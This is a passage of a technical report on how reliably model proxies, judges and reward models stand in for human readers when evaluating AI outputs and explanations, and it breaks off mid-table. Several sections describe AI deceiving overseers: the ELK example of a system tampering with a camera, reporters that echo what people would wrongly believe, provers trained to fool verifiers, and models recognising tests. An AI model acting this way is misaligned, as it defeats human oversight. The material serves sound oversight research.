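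Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), GPT-4 replaced human judges, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted its verdicts well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons, which a developer with a fixed budget for human labels would want to know.

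In both experiments, a model supplied the "true" preferences. If the gold model and the small models both scored long answers higher than people would, the gold score could keep rising while people liked the answers less. People's approval could therefore start to fall earlier than these curves suggest.

### When the judge is a perfect copy of a person

A more accurate reward model would reduce over-optimisation, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that even a perfect model of human judgment would not solve. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it still shows the diamond.

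Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still look fine, so people would approve the plan, and a perfect model of their judgment would reproduce their mistake.

However, the predictor could hardly forecast what a rigged camera will show unless its computation represented the rigging. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples have to come from situations that people understand well enough to label correctly. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those examples perfectly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person who saw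 the video and the actions would believe. It is a listener model in this report's sense, with the video as the message.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

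The human simulator and the direct translator differ only in the last row, which people can't label correctly. Including such cases in the training data would make matters worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training situations, a human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a direct translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator. The same problem arises for the activation oracles in the previous section when an auditor asks about something nobody can check, such as a model's hidden intentions.

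### Proposed replies and their difficulties

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however rare, because they want a method that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples show that a method comes with no guarantee, but not that it would usually fail. They think extra cameras are sensible, for instance, but a capable enough system might find a way to fool all of them. They also argue that training could produce a human simulator, without claiming that it normally would.

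Better labels might come from someone who knows more than the observer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool others who watch the video, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, does as well in training as a direct translator, even though it would still miss tampering that depends on physics no person understands.

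AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a network may need less computation to absorb knowledge from data than any assistant needs to turn it into something people understand. With the same amount of computation, the vault's system would then have learned more than its overseers. People could also try to adopt the best predictive model that training can find, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they could use it to label only the video itself.

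Other proposals keep the labels and penalize features of the human simulator itself. Training could favour simple reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts. But the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and less like human thought, while the model of a person stays the same size. Favouring fast reporters runs into a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues see more hope there because a direct translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already made. With hard enough training questions, this reuse might save more computation than the dictionary requires.

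Training could also penalize a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute the final video, so a direct translator can answer earlier. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and steals the diamond later. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers as early as possible can then say "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

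The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to small changes in the predictor's state. A human simulator could meet this test by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then answering as if that world were real. Its answers would vary as required without being any more informative about the diamond.

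### Training a model to be checkable

When the correct answers are known independently, the labels do not depend on what people believe. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers to study whether people can check a model's reasoning. Training a model only to get the right answer made it more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as this training went on, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably.

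Kirchner and colleagues then used a small model, the verifier, as the measure of how checkable a solution is. In each round of training:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same kind of loss as a reward model. Half of its examples are correct and half are incorrect.
2. A larger model, the prover, solves problems in one of two roles. As a helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a sneaky prover, it should write incorrect ones that the verifier also accepts.
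3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples for the next round.

The verifier therefore keeps meeting fresh attempts to fool it, unlike the frozen listeners in the previous section. The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. This invented batch has an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
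|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution that scores below average gets −1. In the helpful role, an unconvincing correct solution can therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, the time the sneaky prover took to fool the verifier did not consistently increase. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

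Training worked best when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they also say poorly chosen settings could explain both failures.

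Human contractors also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they could check them about as well as the original model's solutions, whereas training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to check. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could rewrite the first one's reasoning for human readers, which might avoid this loss in accuracy.

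A better verifier did not always lead to more readable solutions. In a variant without roles, where the prover's reward was the verifier's score, the verifiers generally became harder to exploit over the rounds, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. With roles, the contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training progressed, as one would expect if people and the verifier miss similar things. Both results come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, so the evidence from the helpful prover is stronger.

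The sneaky solutions also illustrate a risk in having a model rate whether reasoning is readable. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. More of the text made sense, but every solution still contained a serious error, and people in the pilot found these errors harder to spot. As the text became more misleading, an average rating of how clear or sensible it was would have gone up.

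The experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems, which the contractors could probably have solved themselves with more time. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs problems with known answers, and they did not test whether the improvement extends to problems without.

### Model judges on questions without an answer key

Many judgments in the oversight of AI have no known answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists tests of reward models as a research need because people will be unable to evaluate capable systems on some high-stakes tasks. Developers already rely on model judges. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema describes how Anthropic examined whether Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge model scores the result from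 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that an internal sign of recognising the test is connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The comparison depends on the judge using the same boundary between 5 and 6 for every model.

To find out how well models judge such questions, researchers need human labels that other people would agree with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried to collect such labels for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the ten scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

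At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the confident researcher. The resulting preferences matched the confident researcher's 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, which was true of only 50 pairs.

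The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored around 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead over chance could be luck. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time, which suggests some real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could match experts.

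Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which, given its overall score, implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

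Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. In their written justifications, models often relied on which techniques a researcher tended to like. This might predict the researcher's next score without assessing the proposal, which is a modest version of what a human simulator does.

Readers of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could discuss and revise their scores while the models answered alone. One reader also doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion. Each group of 15 proposals got 90 minutes of individual reading and an hour of discussion, which comes to ten minutes per proposal.

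A low score on TASTE doesn't mean that a model is bad at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on designing experiments for eight machine-learning problems, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computing time, although the estimate is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal measures how well the experiments work. TASTE measures agreement with experts before anyone has tried the proposals, so it can't determine who is right when a model and the experts disagree.

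## How errors in the human proxy reach the conclusion

Interpreting an AI system through a human proxy can fail in two ways. The proxy may wrongly predict what people would make of a description, or people may understand the description exactly as the proxy predicts and still be mistaken about what the system computes. Similarly, experts can disagree with a model about a research proposal, and they can also be wrong about whether the proposal would work.

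Suppose a translator renders one of the driving agent's vectors as "near the junction". The model listener and real people both take this to mean within ten metres, and the agent does send the vector at that distance. If the receiving car brakes whenever it gets any message, people will still be wrong about why it brakes. A perfect model of human listeners wouldn't help, because the proxy was already right about how people understand the phrase. Finding the mistake requires an experiment on the receiving car, like Zhang and Emu's test with swapped messages.

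Results of such experiments can also serve as training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to explain a target model using descriptions of its features, the effects of replacing its activations, and the effects of removing parts of its input. A model explained itself better than another model did, even when the other was more capable. The effects of replacing activations and removing input come from the target's own behaviour, so this training addresses the gap between people and the system, but not whether people would understand the explanations correctly.

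### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

A proxy can get the right answer from a message that people would not understand. In the caption game, the network listener picked the right scene from "Mike has a hat" when people could only guess. A proxy can also succeed without using the message at all, as when Poché and colleagues' simulators predicted a classifier's answers from general knowledge. In both cases, the proxy's success makes the message look more useful to people than it is.

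A proxy can also fail where people would succeed, which leads researchers to discard good descriptions. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models the transcripts of games in which one person described one of three items and another had to identify it. When the items were plain colour patches, people were right 90.0% of the time and the best model, Qwen2-VL 72B, was right 87.5% of the time. When each item was a three-by-three grid of patches, people scored 92.7% and the same model scored 66.5%. In one game, the speaker described the grid on the left by saying "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", and all eight models whose answers the paper shows for this example chose the grid on the right.

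Newer models may well do better, but checking Qwen2-VL only on plain patches would not have revealed its weakness on the grids. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) reports a similar weakness in spontaneous conversations where people repeatedly refer to the same objects.

Finally, a proxy can choose the same item as people but assign it a different probability. If the proxy gives cobalt a probability of 99% after "blue" and people give it 72%, both choose cobalt and their agreement rate is perfect. Words for probability are a practical case. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability for each phrase when GPT-4o answers a set of science questions. The average is 0.71 for "I think" and 0.36 for "very likely", the reverse of what most readers would expect, though such averages may be unreliable for phrases the model seldom uses.

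Models can also misread words like "probably" and "unlikely". According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), earlier research found that models convert these words into numbers much as people do, but that a model's prior estimate of whether the statement is true distorts the result far more than a person's does. A proxy with this fault might treat "the agent is probably hiding its goal" as a weak claim because it rates hidden goals as rare.

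### How far a wrong belief shifts a translation

Andreas and colleagues proved their limit on lost reward for listeners who hold exactly the belief that the speaker model implies. The following argument, which is not in their paper, extends the result to people whose beliefs differ from the proxy's. It uses only the triangle inequality, which states that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third.

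Let β be the belief that a vector justifies, m(A) the proxy's belief after phrase A, and h(A) people's belief after the same phrase. Write d for total variation distance, and suppose that d(m, h) is at most e for every phrase. If A is the proxy's best phrase and beats the runner-up B by more than 2e, then

d(β, h(A)) ≤ d(β, m(A)) + e < d(β, m(B)) − e ≤ d(β, h(B))

So A is also better for people than every other candidate phrase. In the colour game, "blue" was 0.22 from the vector's belief and "green" was 0.49. The difference is 0.27, so "blue" is the right choice if the proxy's error on each distance is less than half of that, 0.135. With an error of 0.15, the true distances could be 0.37 for "blue" and 0.34 for "green", and the proxy would have picked the wrong word.

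When the lead is smaller than 2e, the chosen phrase may not be the best one for people, but it is at most 2e further from β than the best one. This applies within a single context. Averages over contexts need extra care because the weights in the 2017 score also come from the speaker model, and errors in that model can give too much weight to the wrong contexts.

The limit on lost reward changes in a similar way. The original proof puts the proxy's belief at most √(D/2) from the belief that the vector justifies, where D is the limit on the divergence. People's belief is then at most √(D/2) + e away. A listener can lose up to twice this distance, so

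lost reward ≤ √(2D) + 2e

With D = 0.02 and a perfect proxy, the limit on the loss is 0.2, where the largest possible loss is 1. If the proxy's beliefs are off by 0.1, the limit rises to 0.4. The new limit has the same problem with averaging over contexts as the original proof.

The rule about a lead of 2e works for total variation distance, but Andreas and colleagues choose translations by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no such guarantee. The overconfident listener from the first section rules out emerald after "blue". Its belief is only 0.04 from people's, well within the safe margin, but the zero for emerald makes the divergence for "blue" infinite, so the program picks "green". It still picks "green" if the zero is replaced with one in ten billion, because the divergence is then 1.06 for "blue" and 1.02 for "green".

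One could require every belief to assign each state a probability of at least c. If people's beliefs also meet this minimum, an error of e changes the divergence by at most e/c, so it cannot reverse a lead of more than 2e/c. With e = 0.04 and c = 0.04, however, the lead would have to exceed 2, and no two phrases in this example differ by that much.

### What an agreement rate allows

Measuring the error e requires people to report whole probability distributions, for example by placing bets. Most researchers report an agreement rate instead, which bounds e much less tightly than one might expect.

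Suppose a proxy is right on 90% of the items in a two-choice task and gives the same answer as a person on 83%. On the other 17%, exactly one of them is right. If the proxy is right on all of these, the person's accuracy is 90% − 17% = 73%. The person's accuracy is highest if they are right on all of the 10% that the proxy gets wrong and wrong on the other 7% where the two disagree, which gives 90% + 10% − 7% = 93%.

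Let a be the proxy's accuracy and g the share of items on which it disagrees with people. Human accuracy can be as low as a − g. It can be as high as a + g, or 2 − a − g if the disagreements outnumber the proxy's mistakes. The table applies these bounds to Andreas and colleagues' results for vectors translated into English, using their agreement rates of 83% for colours and 77% for birds and driving.

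| Game | Translation method | Model listener | Possible human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Belief matching | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.97 |
| Colours | Direct | 0.72 | 0.55 to 0.89 |
| Birds | Belief matching | 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| Birds | Direct | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.80 |
| Driving | Belief matching | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.80 |
| Driving | Direct | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |

The agreement rate implies that people would do better than chance with belief matching for colours and birds, though only just for birds in the worst case. It doesn't establish this for driving. In all three games, the ranges for the two methods overlap. Even these ranges assume that the agreement rate, which probably comes from phrases written by people, also holds for translated vectors.

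The extremes are unlikely. If people disagree with the proxy equally often on the items it gets right and the items it gets wrong, then

human accuracy − ½ = (2 × agreement rate − 1) × (proxy accuracy − ½)

The driving scores of 0.57 and 0.45 become 0.54 and 0.47. Disagreement of this sort shrinks the difference between methods but keeps their order.

Agreement rates include agreement by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models and found that on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa still doesn't show whether the disagreements fall on items where the proxy was right.

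### Errors that reverse a ranking

A proxy that underrates every method by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but rankings can go wrong when the error differs between methods. Suppose one method labels neurons with common words and another uses precise technical terms that the proxy often misreads. The proxy might score 0.80 with the common words and 0.74 with the technical terms, while people would score 0.76 and 0.84, which reverses the ranking. The proxy could still agree with people 85% of the time on each method.

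In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of this for model judges that mark answers right or wrong. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of items, its average score for a system can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, a ranking of two systems is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 34 percentage points when r = 0.83. The best models often differ by only a few percentage points, so a judge would need an agreement rate above 99% to rank them reliably.

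They also proved that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and system B gets those 80 and 15 others right, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. A matches the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that A and the judge both get wrong, so it scores 95. B matches the judge on the 80 and on only 5 others, so it scores 85. Each question that a system gets right and the judge gets wrong lowers the system's score.

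This example assumes that the systems are right whenever the judge is, which is only approximately true of real systems. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, whose own accuracy was 79%, to mark ten leading models on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ranking changed a great deal but did not reverse.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured the effect with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Five judge models re-judged 4,000 of these comparisons, which covered nine chatbots. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put only two in a different order from the human ranking. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, close to the average of 18 for a random order.

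Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. The voters are also an imperfect standard, since they express preferences and may reward style over correctness. Still, collecting more verdicts from a poorly matched judge helped little. On 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced that preference on 22 with 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so on 16 of the 23, even with 100 verdicts per pair.

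Mistakes in the human ratings can mislead researchers who are choosing a proxy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that such mistakes don't change the ranking of two judges if the mistakes shift the ratings in the same direction as the difference between the judges. If they shift the ratings in the opposite direction, the worse judge can rank higher.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

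Many of the methods above generate a set of descriptions and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. A description can score high because it is good or because the proxy errs in its favour, so keeping the top scorer selects for both.

Suppose that people would reach an accuracy of 0.70 with every candidate, and that the proxy's estimate for each one has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected score of the highest-scoring candidate is 0.78 with 10 candidates, 0.83 with 100 and 0.86 with 1,000, although people would still reach only 0.70 with it. If the candidates do differ, the highest-scoring one will usually be better than average for people too, but its score will still be too high.

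Rare, large errors cause more trouble. If one candidate description in 1,000 is nonsense that happens to make the proxy assign the right answer a probability of 1, a set of 10 candidates has a 1% chance of including at least one such description. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and 99% with 5,000. A proxy can therefore pass a check on ordinary descriptions and fail on the ones a large search returns. Training against the proxy is an even more thorough search, as with over-optimised reward models.

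A small average error doesn't make a translation safe. The guarantee for a lead of 2e holds only if the proxy's error is at most e on every phrase. If only the average error is that small, the program may choose the phrase on which the proxy's error is largest.

### When the describer and the reader share mistakes

Suppose a language model misuses a word in 10% of the descriptions it writes. People read the word in its ordinary sense, so they succeed only on the other 90%. A reader from an unrelated model family might make its own mistakes on an independent 10%, and so succeed on about 81%. A reader from the same family that shares the describer's misunderstanding would succeed on 100%. The unrelated reader makes the descriptions look somewhat worse than they are, while the related one hides the problem entirely. Earlier examples, such as Qwen3's success with its own clues in the number-guessing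 game, fit this pattern.

Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

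Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of model judges provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

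Errors were about as correlated between strong models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between strong and small models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures how far the judges' errors average out, so adding worse judges can raise it without making the panel more accurate.

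In other panels, too, there are items that every judge gets wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), all nine judges failed on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction between two sentences where the human label was something else. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found up to 38 such items per dataset with 32 judges, but notes that hard items could produce the same pattern. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the small models' errors, the correlation among the strong models hardly changed on their main dataset.

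*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher error correlation, 0.77, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and surprising events make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the contrast may be partly due to the choice of questions.

Shared habits can also make a judge favour answers from its own model family. This bias is hard to measure because that family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers the same and changed the judge. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, which was 7.6 points higher than the 0.544 from judges in three other families. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have suggested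 a lift of 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also the strongest.

All four model families that Awuni and colleagues tested favoured their own text, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from the others, and accounting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examined medical answers, found that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Familiarity would explain why hiding names achieves so little, though these results don't prove that it causes the preference.

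Not every model has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Han and Kim found that, compared with human voters, Flash-Lite and Opus 5.5 favoured their own companies' chatbots, while Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. Arena (2026), which runs the site where the votes were cast, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. In the same analysis, which Han and Kim cite, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve of Arena's judges chose the same answer. A single voter can be careless or have unusual tastes, so some of that disagreement is not due to errors by the judges.

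*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models explain a target model's features better the more closely they resemble it. A model related to the target may therefore write the best descriptions but be a poor test of whether people would understand them.

### Whose language the proxy learned

So far, "people" has meant a single group with a single belief. But real proxies learn from particular groups, such as the crowd workers who played the driving game or the Arena users who vote on answers, and other readers may use words differently from those groups.

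Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues allowed for this inconsistency when grouping people by their answers, and estimated that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. People also overestimated how many others would answer as they did, so an annotator is unlikely to notice that a description will puzzle someone else.

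Marti and colleagues report an average reliability between people of 50% and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But they give a range of 33% to 62% across words, and with two options, average agreement in a large group can't fall much below 50%, so the figure is probably not a simple agreement rate. The questions are also about similarity, and two people who disagree about how similar penguins and whales are can still both point to a finch. Such differences probably matter less for naming an object than for a description like "animals similar to finches", which relies on the reader's sense of what is similar.

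*Centroid analysis* cites other evidence from ordinary writing. A comparison of 1,010 concepts across 41 languages found that meanings differed more between languages with little cultural or historical contact. An analysis of 500 Reddit users found differences between individuals, and even within one individual's writing on different topics.

A proxy trained on a mixture of groups can match the pooled data perfectly and still be wrong about everyone. Suppose half of readers assign probability 0.9 to "near the junction" meaning within ten metres, and the other half assign it 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.5, which is a total variation distance of 0.4 from either group. By the triangle inequality, if two groups' beliefs are a distance k apart, no single proxy can be closer than k/2 to both. Here k is 0.8, so the term 2e in the limit on lost reward is at least 0.8 for one of the groups, however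 much data the proxy learns from.

A proxy that is given the group it stands in for can avoid this, but only if researchers decide beforehand who will read the descriptions. Crowd workers described the neurons for MILAN, but the people who read neuron descriptions are more likely to be engineers or auditors. An engineer who reads "edge" in a description of an image network probably takes it to mean any sharp change in brightness, while a crowd worker might use the word only for the border of an object.

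## Checking and correcting a human proxy

An engineer and a crowd worker who understand "edge" differently need different proxies, so the first step in checking a proxy is to decide which of them it stands for. A full check goes in this order:

1. State who the people are and what they have to do. "Engineers who read a neuron description and predict which of ten images activate the neuron" is specific enough to recruit for, and "humans" is not.
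2. Collect their answers on the system's own output, not only on phrases written by people. If a search chose the descriptions, the sample should come from the ones it returned.
3. Have several people answer each item, and compare the proxy's agreement with them to their agreement with one another. A rate of 70% is poor if two people agree on 95% of items and respectable if they agree on 70%.
4. Collect human answers for every method in the comparison, and check whether the proxy ranks the methods as people do.
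5. Repeat the human check after any training against the proxy, because the training can make it a less accurate guide to people, as it did with the frozen listener in the caption game.

Step 4 takes the most effort. If people read 400 translations from each of two methods and understand about three-quarters of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points. Detecting a gap half that size would take about four times as many readings.

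A researcher can find some of a proxy's faults without human readers by running it with no explanation or a shuffled one, adding a label-leakage baseline, paraphrasing the messages, or trying an ensemble of listeners. These checks take little enough effort to do first, but a proxy can pass all of them and still interpret a description differently from people.

### Tests for replacing annotators

Step 3 leaves open how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a definite pass mark. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

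1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the left-out person match the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the model's success rate is significantly higher than the person's success rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

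Suppose the model does at least as well as the left-out person on 80 of 100 items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85, so the model is slightly behind. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. On the same answers, the model doesn't significantly beat this person when ε is 0.1 (p = 0.20), but it does when ε is 0.2 (p = 0.006). A pass therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up for a lower cost.

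Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Within the dataset of skin lesion pictures, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. In another dataset, the models acted as speakers, describing tangram figures as people had done, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed.

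A model can pass even if it is usually wrong. In one dataset, annotators had to name the relationship between two associated words. GPT-4o matched the majority answer only 38% of the time and still passed, because pairs of annotators agreed only 33% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the task is to assign labels, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the annotators' majority answer. This is reasonable for a judge that has to return one verdict, but it is a weakness when testing a listener model, because the test doesn't penalize overconfidence.

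The test doesn't suit data in which different people label different items, such as votes on a public website. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it by ignoring who gave each label. The adapted test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. It repeats this on many random resamples, and the model passes if any loss of agreement is reliably smaller than 10% of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so the loss must be smaller than 0.04.

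Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95, but that figure is somewhat inflated, because picking the best of up to five prompts on the same items also selects for luck. Results varied widely by task, with every model passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness.

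One dataset of small photographs came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the more accurate combinations of model and prompt were the ones that passed. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The safety researchers in TASTE at first agreed barely more often than chance, so they would probably not have met that threshold.

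### Subtracting the proxy's error

A proxy that fails such a test can still help if researchers measure its average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small set of real measurements with many predictions from a model. The method makes no assumptions about how the model works. For a simple percentage, it amounts to

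corrected rate = proxy's rate on the large set − (proxy's rate on the human-read sample − people's rate on that sample)

Suppose that a proxy reads 10,000 translations and reports that people would understand 84% of them. People and the proxy both read a further 400, which the researchers drew at random from the same source:

| | People understand | People do not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy predicts that they will | 288 | 52 |
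| Proxy predicts that they won't | 16 | 44 |

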